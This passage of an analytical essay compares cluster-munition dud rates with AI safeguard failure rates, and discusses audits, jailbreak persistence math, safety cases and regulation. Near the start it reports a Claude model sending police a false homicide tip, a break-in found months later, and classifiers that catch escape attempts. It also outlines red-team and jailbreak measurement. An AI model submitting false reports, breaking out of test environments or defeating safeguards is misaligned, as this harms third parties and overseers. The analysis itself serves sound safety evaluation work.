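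The police had not noticed either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. A working backup layer can hide the failure of the layer before it unless somebody reviews what the backup catches.

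The wording of the rules may also have made the tip harder to detect. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for broken instructions could have passed the tip as acceptable.

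Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in the review in its tests. These tests covered known failures, so they provide little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has described yet. The company evidently wants more evidence, because it has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster form of detection, a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

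To calculate a failure rate from cases found by looking back, a judge would also need to know the number of runs in which a model faced a similar temptation and the share of failures that the search would have caught. The rate would still apply only to tests and internal work, because customers give Claude different tasks and it runs with different safeguards when they use it.

### Firing records and tagged bomblets

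Kenneth Israel's task force faced the same shortage of information about American munitions. Troops in combat did not routinely record where duds were or how many there were, and the armed services kept their test data in separate systems. Fuze makers had no direct contact with commanders in the field and no access to a central record of how their products performed. The task force made three proposals that would help count failures.

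The first was the database of munitions fired, which all the services were to share during a war and immediately afterwards. Its stated purposes were to help troops move safely and to speed up clearance, but it would also have given later investigators the number of demands, which the surveyors in Lebanon had to reconstruct from shell debris.

An AI developer could keep a similar record of harmful requests, listing the kind of request, the model and safeguard versions, and what the safeguard did. Judges could then calculate failures per harmful request, which is more useful than failures per 100,000 replies. A gun crew knows when it has fired, but a developer has to rely on a grader to recognise harmful requests, so the count of harmful requests also needs correcting for the grader's errors.

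Israel's task force also wanted manufacturers to fit munitions with radio tags so that clearance teams could find the duds. The military was already developing such tags to track supplies. The task force advised against tagging all the cluster munitions in storage, because fitting the tags would cost far more than the tags themselves. Tagging only the containers that release the bomblets might still help identify contaminated areas.

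The closest AI equivalent is a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in a model's output that identifies its source. If police find a harmful document, they might use a watermark to identify the model that wrote it. A developer that hosts the model could then look for the conversation and find out why the safeguard failed. But Bengio and colleagues warn that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade watermarks, so they would help trace careless users more often than careful ones. Like tags on duds, watermarks also help only with failures that somebody finds, and calculating a failure rate would still require a record of how often the safeguard was needed.

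The task force's third proposal was to send results from combat back to the manufacturers. It suggested that teams collecting data after a battle include people with experience buying weapons, who would know what information a manufacturer needs. Similarly, police, hospitals and security companies that see the results of AI misuse could report them to the people who train the safeguards. The reports would need enough detail for a developer to match them with its own records, such as the date, the model and the wording of the output.

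### The privacy cost of an audit

Most people whose conversations are audited have done nothing wrong. At 33 failures per 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 99,967 in which the safeguard did not fail. Some of those conversations will be about illnesses, marriages or legal trouble.

Automated grading reduces the number of conversations that people have to read. In the earlier example, staff would read only the 30 flagged conversations, 10 of them harmless. But to measure what the grader misses, they would also have to read conversations it did not flag, perhaps thousands of them. Planted cases avoid much of this reading, because the testers write them and so already know what they contain.

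Developers can remove names before anyone reads a conversation, restrict access to a few auditors and publish only totals. They can also let users opt out, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation. But if people who plan to do harm are more likely to opt out, the audit will underestimate the failure rate, and a larger sample will not correct the bias.

Finding past failures requires keeping records for a long time. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened, and could not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days. Those transcripts came from the company's own tests. Keeping every customer's conversations for seven months would create a much larger privacy risk, including the risk of theft. A developer could delete the text sooner and keep only counts, but it could not then search for kinds of failure that the grader was not set up to detect.

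### What remains for open-weight models

Most of these methods need usage records or the ability to make repairs. The developer of an open-weight model has neither once people run their own copies.

| Method | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Works on logged conversations | Only where a company runs copies and logs their use |
| Planted cases | Work on any monitored traffic | The same exception |
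| Scheduled re-testing | Finds weaknesses that the developer can repair | Finds weaknesses that remain in existing copies |
| Two channels | Work if they are independent | Only with outside investigators |
| Record of demands | The developer can keep one | Nobody can keep a complete one |
| Watermarks | Can lead back to a conversation | Users can remove them, and there may be no log to trace |
| Surveys and harm statistics | Work, but are imprecise | Work, but are imprecise |

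Testers can still download altered versions of a model from public websites and measure how often each one answers harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that people have trained numerous open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. To combine the results, a tester multiplies each version's failure rate by its share of use and adds them up:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of harmful requests sent to version i × failure rate of version i)

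Download counts are a poor substitute for the share of harmful requests that each version of a model receives. Suppose 90 percent of downloads are of the original model, which fails on 1 percent of harmful requests, and 10 percent are of a version without refusals, which fails on 95 percent. Weighting by downloads gives an overall failure rate of about 10 percent. But people with harmful aims will prefer the version without refusals. If it receives half of all harmful requests, the overall rate is 48 percent. Download counts also omit private copies.

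Surveys can reach people whose use nobody logs, although few will admit to a crime. In a technique called *randomised response*, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the researcher can still calculate the true share:

true share = 2 × (share who say "yes") − 1

If 52 percent say "yes", about 4 percent have done what the question describes. The coin adds so much noise that even with 10,000 respondents the margin of error is about two percentage points, and some people will lie anyway. Such a survey could measure a common abuse, such as making fake nude images of classmates, but could not count the few people who have asked a model for help with a weapon. People who say "yes" may also not know which model they used or whether it had a safeguard.

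The last resort is to count the harm itself. A researcher compares the number of cases after a model's release with the number expected without it:

extra cases = observed cases − expected cases

The expected number of cases is a guess based on earlier trends, and other causes of harm can change at the same time. If a country normally has 1,000 cases of some fraud a month, give or take 100, an extra 50 won't stand out. A larger rise might be due to another model, a new kind of payment app or better reporting by victims. For attacks that happen less than once a decade, harm statistics would give no useful warning before the first disaster.

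## Working out what a safeguard buys

To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, a judge needs to know what people do after a refusal as well as how often the safeguard fails. Someone who is refused may give up, reword the request or switch to another model, and the safeguard prevents harm only if that person ends up without help. A developer who trusts a safeguard can also release the model more widely as a result, which adds harm.

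### Five inputs

A judge can combine these effects in one calculation:

harm averted = A × s × n × h − X

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Harmful attempts a year that would happen with or without the safeguard |
| s | Share of those attempts that the safeguard stops in real use |
| n | Share of the stopped attempts in which the person finds no other route |
| h | Average harm from an attempt that gets help, counting those that come to nothing |
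| X | Harm from extra use that the safeguard encourages |

An attempt here is one person's effort to reach one harmful goal, so one attempt may call on the safeguard hundreds of times. Getting help from an altered copy of the same model counts as a failure of the safeguard and lowers s. Turning to another company's model or a library counts as another route and lowers n.

### A hosted example

Suppose that 20,000 people a year try to use a company's chatbot for online fraud. All the inputs in this example are invented. In tests the chatbot refused 99 percent of single harmful requests, but some people keep rewording their requests, so the safeguard stops only 80 percent of attempts. Of the people it stops, 70 percent switch to another model and 30 percent give up. Each attempt that gets help causes an average loss of $500.

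1. The safeguard stops 20,000 × 0.80 = 16,000 attempts.
2. In 16,000 × 0.30 = 4,800 of them, the person has no other route.
3. That averts 4,800 × $500 = $2.4 million in losses.
4. Because the company trusts the safeguard, it also lets the chatbot send emails, which attracts another 2,000 attempts. A fifth of them get help, and 30 percent of those people had no other route. The extra use costs 2,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × $500 = $60,000.
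5. The safeguard therefore averts $2.34 million a year.

Someone who simply multiplied 20,000 attempts by the 99 percent refusal rate and by $500 would have claimed $9.9 million.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other route (n) | 30% | 5–60% | $0.39–4.68 million |
| Attempts (A) | 20,000 | 10,000–40,000 | $1.14–4.74 million |
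| Harm per attempt that gets help (h) | $500 | $250–1,000 | $1.17–4.68 million |
| Share stopped (s) | 80% | 60–95% | $1.68–2.84 million |
| Extra attempts | 2,000 | 20,000–0 | $1.80–2.40 million |

The share of people with no other route, n, changes the answer most, by a factor of 12 across its range. The ranges are also invented, but a wide one is reasonable for n because a developer, though able to test its own refusals, can't track what people do after they leave.

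If the safeguard stopped 99 percent of attempts instead of 80 percent, it would avert $2.97 million of harm. A failure rate of 20 percent rather than 1 percent therefore reduces the benefit by only about a fifth, but it raises the number of people who get help, out of the original 20,000, from 200 to 4,000. A judge can tolerate a large error in the failure rate when deciding whether a safeguard is worth having, but not when deciding whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

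### An open-weight example

Now suppose a developer publishes the weights of a similar model, and 5,000 people a year try to use it for fraud. Refusal training stops only 20 percent of them, because the others find or make a copy that no longer refuses. If n and h stay the same, the safeguard averts 5,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × $500 = $150,000 a year.

This assumes that the developer would have published the weights anyway. If it published them only because it trusted the safeguard, then without the safeguard nobody could have used the model for fraud. With the safeguard, 4,000 people get help, 1,200 of them had no other route, and they cause $600,000 in losses. In that case, the safeguard has prevented no losses and has led to a harmful release.

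Let q be the probability that the safeguard tipped the decision to release. The expected harm averted is then

A × n × h × (s − q) = $750,000 × (0.20 − q)

The safeguard reduces expected harm only if q is smaller than s. Here s is 20 percent, so a 20 percent chance that the safeguard tipped the decision cancels its benefit. When q is zero, raising n from 5 to 60 percent increases the gain from $25,000 to $300,000. Raising q from 0 to 1 turns a gain of $150,000 into a loss of $600,000, so q is the input to investigate first. If the safeguard stopped 80 percent of attempts, q would have to exceed 80 percent before it did more harm than good.

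The calculation leaves out the good that people do with the model, which may justify the release whatever the safeguard achieves.

### Estimates for larger harms

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation for hacking in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a programming interface open to the public and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

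Anterola and colleagues' central guesses imply that public access to a model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion a year in damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it would be under public access. This result rests on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted exposure would be 7.5 percent at the low end of that interval and 0.75 percent at the high end. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to single incidents, not yearly totals. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They offer the percentages as targets for auditors and have no evidence that any existing safeguard meets those targets.

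For biological weapons, the best available inputs are expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the forecast fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies took measures against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

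By these figures, the measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 90 percent. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, they would avert an expected 850 deaths a year. But the estimate covers jailbreak defences and DNA screening together, so a developer cannot credit all of it to its own safeguard. It is also a judgment about how well the measures would work, made by people who had underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most of them did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

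Harm may also grow more slowly than the help a model gives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether AI models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely, presumably because an attack takes more than laboratory skill. If they are right, a safeguard that removed the fivefold improvement would halve the risk, whereas it would cut the risk by 80 percent if risk rose in proportion to skill.

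### People who keep trying

The hosted example assumed that a safeguard which refuses 99 percent of requests stops only 80 percent of people. Repeated attempts can account for the whole difference. If a safeguard fails on a share p of tries and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Failure rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
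|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a safeguard fails on 1 percent of requests, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting help. Suppose that half of the people who want help with fraud ask once, a quarter try ten times and a quarter try a hundred times. About 19 percent of them get help, and the most persistent quarter accounts for 85 percent of the successes. The safeguard therefore stops only 81 percent of these people, even though its failure rate per request is the same as in the tests.

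The formula overstates the danger when tries resemble each other. If 1 percent of wordings always work and the rest never do, someone who sends the same wording a hundred times still has a 1 percent chance of success. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 6.7 percent of the time, and at least one in a hundred would almost always succeed. But if these attackers can easily find a weak point in half of the safeguards and can't find one in the other half, a hundred tries would succeed only half the time. Testers can show which case applies by publishing the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

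A developer of a hosted model can also limit repeated tries. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of success per account falls from 63 to 18 percent, though the person may open another account.

The formula understates the danger when people learn from each refusal, and especially when they share what they find. Suppose each try has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and 1,000 people try ten times each. Each person has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent. If the finder posts it online, everyone else's next try will probably succeed. The universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

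### Stating the benefit as time

Against persistent people, it is therefore more useful to say how much time or money a safeguard adds to an attempt than to say it "stops 99 percent of requests". The AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold rise in effort, from ten minutes with a publicly known attack to more than seven hours when its experts had to invent a new one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop one.

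The value of those extra hours depends on how long people will persist. Suppose half of would-be attackers give up within ten minutes, 45 percent would carry on for up to seven hours, and 5 percent would go on longer. Raising the time a jailbreak takes from ten minutes to seven hours stops an additional 45 percent, but adding another seven hours stops at most 5 percent more. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, everyone else again needs only minutes.

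The AI Security Institute points out that building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so eventually someone will offer that ability without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay the point at which it becomes cheap and widely available, a delay the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". In the calculation above, n shrinks as unprotected models catch up. If n dropped from 30 percent to zero six months after the chatbot's release, the safeguard would avert about $1.2 million in total, rather than $2.3 million every year. It could be worth more if banks used the six months to improve their fraud checks.

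### From red-team hours to yearly risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn added time into an estimate of risk. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their imaginary developer hosts a model that could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause a large-scale disaster. It proceeds as follows:

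1. Experts write a set of requests that such a novice would plausibly make.
2. A red team tries to get answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long each member takes. Every answer gets a score between 0, for no help, and 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's.
3. A separate team measures how much time a banned user needs to get a new account, and the developer adds this to the red team's times.
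4. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, both with no assistant and with an unprotected one. They also estimate how many novices try each year and how long they persist.
5. The developer adds the time spent evading safeguards to the curve for the unprotected assistant, then calculates the yearly risk.

The red team's members own no shares in the company and earn more when they succeed, so they have no financial reason to go easy on the safeguards.

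Step 5 uses this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a novice needs answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success with the unprotected and protected assistants. If 60 requests at two a day would take 30 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 20, the novice's chance of success after 50 days is what it would have been after 30 days without the safeguards.

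The yearly risk is then

R = A × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where A is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how the time people are willing to spend is distributed. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and subtracts R with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the release adds. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, evidently by mistake.)

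In an invented example, 20 novices a year attempt an attack that would cause $50 million in damage. Half are willing to spend 30 days on it, and the other half 90 days. Evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so a novice who spends 30 days gets only as far as they would in 15 days with an unprotected assistant.

| Assistant | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected damage a year |
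|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | $15 million |
| Unprotected | 4% | 10% | $70 million |
| Protected | 2% | 6% | $40 million |

The safeguards avert $30 million a year, but the release still adds $25 million compared with no assistant. A developer could truthfully publish either number, so a judge should ask for both. The judge should also check whether the row for no assistant accounts for rival models that the novices could use instead.

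The method assumes that attempts are independent and that safeguards affect them only by taking up the attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose inputs that overstate the risk. To allow for a shared jailbreak, they simulate one that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit because novices need weeks or months to complete an attack. A developer that keeps its red team working after release and can improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

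Clymer and colleagues point out that this argument does not work for harms that need only a few requests. It also does not work for open-weight models, because their developers cannot restrict access later. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The model's main advantage over a refusal rate is that a critic can see which input to dispute.

It assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, but experience with the M85 suggests that trust in a safeguard can change how much people use what it protects.

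### Extra use

In its report on the 2003 war in Iraq, Human Rights Watch suggests that British forces may have taken less care over where they fired M85 shells because they expected few duds. Its evidence is a remark by a British officer, Colonel Baldwin, that there was "less of a reluctance to use them" because they were more reliable.

We can't tell from one officer's remark how many extra shells the British fired. Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War* also reports a British precaution, which required an observer or a drone to confirm that no civilians were present before each strike. But the behaviour of some American units is consistent with the remark. Human Rights Watch reports that they chose not to fire cluster munitions because their own troops would have to cross the duds. Soldiers who expect fewer duds should therefore be less reluctant to fire cluster munitions.

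A rise in use can cancel a real improvement. Human Rights Watch gives a reported dud rate of 14 percent for the American equivalent of the M85. Suppose an army replaces it with a bomblet that it believes has a dud rate of 1 percent but whose true rate is 10 percent. A thousand of the old bomblets leave 140 duds, and so do 1,400 of the new ones, so the new bomblet leaves more duds in total if use rises by more than 40 percent. A commander willing to leave 140 duds might accept firing 14,000 of the new bomblets, because at the believed rate they would leave only that many. They would actually leave 1,400.

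The smaller the improvement, the less extra use it takes to cancel the benefit. In the Norwegian test, the M85's self-destruct device cut the dud rate only from 1.38 to 1.11 percent, so 25 percent more firing would have left about as many duds as there were without the device.

In AI, the extra use may begin when a safeguard leads a developer to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. If those developers would otherwise have held the models back, the safeguards made all later use of the models possible, including harmful use. A business might also drop a human check because it trusts a model's refusals. Before crediting a safeguard with averting harm, an evaluator should ask what the developer and its customers would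 have done without it.

A low failure rate, even if accurate, can still mean a lot of harm when use is heavy. Israeli media reports suggest that Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon in 2006. King and colleagues calculate that a dud rate of 1 percent would still have left 40,000 duds. The local mine action centre considered 25 percent realistic, which would mean a million. Norwegian People's Aid compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10 percent of warheads and bomblets failed, 500 missiles of the first kind would leave 50 duds, and 500 of the second would leave 47,500. An AI developer that reports a 1 percent failure rate should also say how many harmful requests it expects.

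### Whether the munition gap can correct an AI test

If the M85's dud rate in Lebanon was about 10 percent, it was 9 times the rate in the large Norwegian test and nearly 14 times the rate British commanders had assumed. The same factor may not hold for AI. If it did, a developer that reports a 1 percent failure rate would have to plan for 9 to 14 percent.

The comparison is worth taking seriously. AI developers, like munition makers, usually test their own products and benefit from a low failure rate. Both can choose what counts as a failure, as the M85's manufacturer did when it left unarmed duds out of its count. Both find it easier to test in orderly conditions than in those that cause trouble, such as muddy fields for munitions or users who spend a week on one request for AI. In both fields, an easy test also leaves the backup layer almost untested.

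But the factor varies even among munitions. The M85's gap is a factor of less than 5 when measured against the British range test. The BLU-97's was less than 2, and the gap for the land mines in Kuwait was apparently about 170. Nobody has fully explained the M85's gap, so a judge cannot tell whether its causes are present in another system.

One jailbreak may work on every copy of an AI model, whereas a bomblet that fails in one field does not make bomblets in other fields fail. A model's failure rate can therefore jump from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in a day, which no one could predict from an average for Lebanon. Attackers also adapt to better safeguards, unlike the soft ground that bomblets land on. Both differences suggest that a factor of 10 could be far too low for determined users.

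Other differences could make the gap smaller. The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for all users at once, whereas nobody can repair a shell's bomblets after it is fired. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its safeguards against new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Direct evidence on AI is also less alarming for ordinary use, where OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed content were too low by a factor of only about 1.4 overall. Anyone judging a safeguard who has such evidence about the model in question should prefer it to a figure from artillery.

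The last difference is that surveyors can count duds left on the ground but not harmful answers from private copies of a model. A judge who applied the munition factor to those answers might therefore never learn whether it was right.

A judge therefore cannot use the munition gap to estimate the true failure rate from a test result, but can use it to stress-test a decision. The judge raises the tested failure rate tenfold, repeats the benefit calculation and sees whether the decision would change. In the hosted fraud example, a failure rate of 10 percent per try would mean that the safeguard stopped about 54 percent of people instead of 80 percent. It would still avert about $1.5 million a year, or $1.3 million if the rate were 14 percent, so the company should keep it. But more than 9,000 of the original 20,000 people would get help, up from about 4,000. If they were seeking a weapon instead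 of a $500 fraud, a decision to release the model that depended on the lower number would fail the stress test.

The same test doesn't work for the open-weight model, because its safeguard already fails in 80 percent of attempts and that rate can't rise tenfold. For this model, the judge should assume that everyone who wants a copy that doesn't refuse requests has one, and ask whether the developer would still publish the weights.

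## Setting rules when the failure rate cannot be checked

A judge who stress-tests a claimed failure rate can decide whether to rely on one safeguard. A regulator or a company board has a harder task, because it must write a rule for people who may want to do as little as possible to comply. It can set a maximum failure rate, require design features, limit how people use the product, demand records, or make someone pay for the damage. These rules differ mainly in what an outsider would need to catch someone breaking them.

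| Rule | Example for munitions | What an outsider needs to check it | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum failure rate | At most 1 percent duds | Thousands of test firings, or counts of bomblets fired and duds left | Harmful answers to at most 1 percent of harmful requests |
| Required features | A self-destruct device in every bomblet | One bomblet to take apart | A filter on the model's output |
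| Limits on use | No firing into inhabited areas | A map and the strike locations | Access for vetted customers only |
| Records and disclosure | A log of every round fired | The log, and evidence from the ground to compare with it | Counts of harmful requests and reports of incidents |
| Liability for the clean-up | Whoever fired the bomblets pays to clear the duds | Proof of who fired them | Compensation for victims of a harmful answer |

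A required feature is easy to see, but its presence does not prove that it works. On the Norwegian range, the self-destruct device failed in about a quarter of the M85 bomblets that needed it.

Limits on use vary in how well an outsider can check them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes a 2009 export law, later renewed by Congress, that requires buyers to agree not to use these weapons where civilians are known to be present or in areas where civilians normally live. After a strike, an outsider can use a map to check whether civilians normally live in the area, but whether civilians were known to be present depends on what a commander knew at the time.

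Two identical bills introduced in 2013 would have required the president to report a munition's failure rate to Congress before American forces used it, if the rate exceeded 1 percent. Congress could easily have checked whether it had received the report, but it would have had to trust the failure rate in it.

Liability works even if nobody knows the failure rate, because the cost rises with the number of duds that clearance teams find. The same bills would have required a clean-up plan after any American use. Another bill would have made countries that received American cluster munitions recover the duds immediately and help injured civilians. But it can be difficult to prove who is responsible. A clearance team can often identify a bomblet's type and maker, but a harmful document from a private copy of a model may carry no sign of its origin. Liability can also give companies a reason to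 keep poor logs, since they pay only for failures traced to them. Regulators who rely on liability also need to require records.

### The 1 percent rule for bomblets

The US Defense Department's 2001 goal that 99 percent of bomblets should work applied only to future weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department decided in June 2008 that any cluster munitions American forces used after 2018 had to leave less than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, and it allowed no exceptions. Until then, the senior commander of a region had to approve any use of munitions with a higher failure rate.

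The limit influenced purchases because the department had its own test results. In December 2008 the Army stopped buying a guided-rocket warhead whose bomblets had a dud rate as high as 5 percent. A maximum failure rate can be a useful rule for a buyer who runs the tests.

Outsiders could not check it so easily, partly because the result depended heavily on the wording. The export law sets a similar limit of 1 percent but applies it to bomblets "after arming", which appears to exclude duds that never armed. On the Norwegian range, more than 1 percent of M85 bomblets were duds, but well under 1 percent were armed duds.

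The law also requires the rate to hold "across the range of intended operational environments", which makes the requirement much stricter. Testers would need a large sample for each kind of ground and weather. The Congressional Research Service doubted that munitions would achieve that rate outside controlled conditions, even with a self-deactivation feature.

The 2008 limit never took full effect. The policy allowed no exceptions, but the department that wrote it could change it. Progress on replacements was slow, and in 2017 the department decided that its forces could keep using older cluster munitions until they had enough safer ones, as The Intercept reports in *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons*.

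### The shells for Ukraine

In 2023 the United States gave Ukraine artillery shells filled with older types of bomblet. While the government was considering the transfer, the Pentagon said it would send only newer variants with dud rates below 2.35 percent. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* notes that any rate above 1 percent would require a waiver from Congress's restrictions. Military Times gives a range of 2 to 14 percent for American bomblets of this family, and the Army's July 2000 study also gives a figure of 14 percent.

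One of the American shells, the M864, holds 72 bomblets. A thousand of these shells would leave fewer than 1,700 duds at the Pentagon's rate of 2.35 percent and about 10,000 at 14 percent. Both rates could be accurate if the newer variants are better, but official figures for artillery bomblets had disagreed widely before. A Ukrainian farmer or a member of Congress would need to know how many bomblets the testers fired, onto what ground and with how much propellant before giving the Pentagon's rate much weight.

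### The Army's new shell

The Army plans to replace its older bomblets with new types, including those in a 155 mm shell called the XM1208. In a deal signed in September 2025 and reported in 2026, the Pentagon agreed to pay Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, $210 million to produce the shell over three years. The Army wants a dud rate below 1 percent.

Each shell releases nine bomblets. A proximity fuze should set each one off about 1.5 metres above the ground, scattering about 1,200 tungsten fragments. If that fuze fails, the bomblet has four others: an impact fuze, a burning fuze like the M85's, and two electronic fuzes. The Army argues that such a shell can hit troops and light vehicles spread over an area while leaving fewer duds than older shells. American officials have also argued that without cluster munitions, armies would fire more ordinary shells and rockets and destroy more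 roads, power lines and other infrastructure.

Critics reply that soft soil and ageing fuzes make dud rates in war much higher than in tests. When The Intercept asked about the failure rate, an Army spokesman said the shell had undergone "all required testing" and complied with Pentagon policy, but gave no figure. Photographs from Lebanon suggest that Israel has fired its own version of the shell there, but nobody has published a failure rate from the field. Human Rights Watch's *US*, a statement opposing the purchase, also objects that bomblets scattered over a wide area hit soldiers and civilians indiscriminately even when they explode as intended, a problem that no fuze can fix.

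The five fuzes may share a weakness, as the M85's two fuzes did. The Army could address this doubt by publishing, for each fuze, how many bomblets needed it in tests and how often it failed.

The small number of bomblets is a more dependable improvement, because an outsider can confirm that each shell holds nine. If the XM1208's dud rate turned out to be 10 percent, ten times the target, each shell would leave 0.9 duds on average. An M864 at the Pentagon's rate of 2.35 percent leaves 1.7. The new shell would lose this advantage if crews had to fire twice as many to get the same effect.

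Having fewer bomblets per shell also makes the failure rate harder to prove. The Norwegians tested 9,408 M85 bomblets from 192 shells. Testing that many bomblets from XM1208s would take more than 1,000 shells.

### Banning a design instead

The states that negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions chose a rule without a failure rate. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

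- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if it does not explode.

A shell with 49 M85 bomblets of 300 grams each fails the first two conditions, so there is no need to settle whether its dud rate is 1 or 10 percent. The XM1208 meets the first condition but fails another, because its bomblets burst at a set height over an area instead of seeking out a single target. The Army's own brochure is therefore enough to show that the Convention bans the XM1208, even if its dud rate is zero.

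The main argument against a design rule is that it can forbid a reliable weapon and permit an unreliable one, because including an electronic self-destruct device doesn't prove that the device will work. A shell with ten bomblets is illegal even if they all work, while one with nine that often fail may be legal. American officials also objected that cluster munitions made up as much as half of the indirect fire available to some units, and they preferred to reduce the number of duds with better technology.

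Defenders of the Convention can answer that its limit on the number of submunitions in each munition still protects people when the devices fail. Even if every submunition in an exempt munition were a dud, it would leave at most nine duds, while an M864 leaves about ten at a dud rate of 14 percent. The conditions for exemption are also hard to meet by choosing easy tests or defining failure narrowly.

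States may reject a rule even when it is easy to check. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave it, while other eastern European governments, fearing war with Russia, were considering doing the same. Lithuania argued that newer munitions are less dangerous to civilians, which would support a maximum failure rate rather than a ban on designs. But that argument depends on test results that outsiders would have to take on trust.

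### What AI companies promise

Most leading AI developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy explaining how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all 12 frameworks it compared included safeguards for released models. Most did not rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

The promises usually describe a result without giving a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 rules out releasing a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic's framework at that time required that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Both standards resemble a maximum failure rate, but neither specifies the rate, so even an outsider with full access to the tests could not say for certain whether a company had complied.

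Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same group of frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. The results for safeguards against misuse included these:

| Criterion | Highest score | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds for safeguards | 10% | No company set a limit such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent |
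| Proof that safeguards meet their thresholds | 25% | Six companies described some testing or review, but none gave proof |
| Verification by outsiders | 25% | Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, described a process, and both made it optional |

On this scale, 25 percent means a framework addresses part of a criterion in little detail. Stelling and colleagues graded the written frameworks rather than what companies do, so a company with good safeguards and a vague policy would score badly. The researchers work or have worked for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

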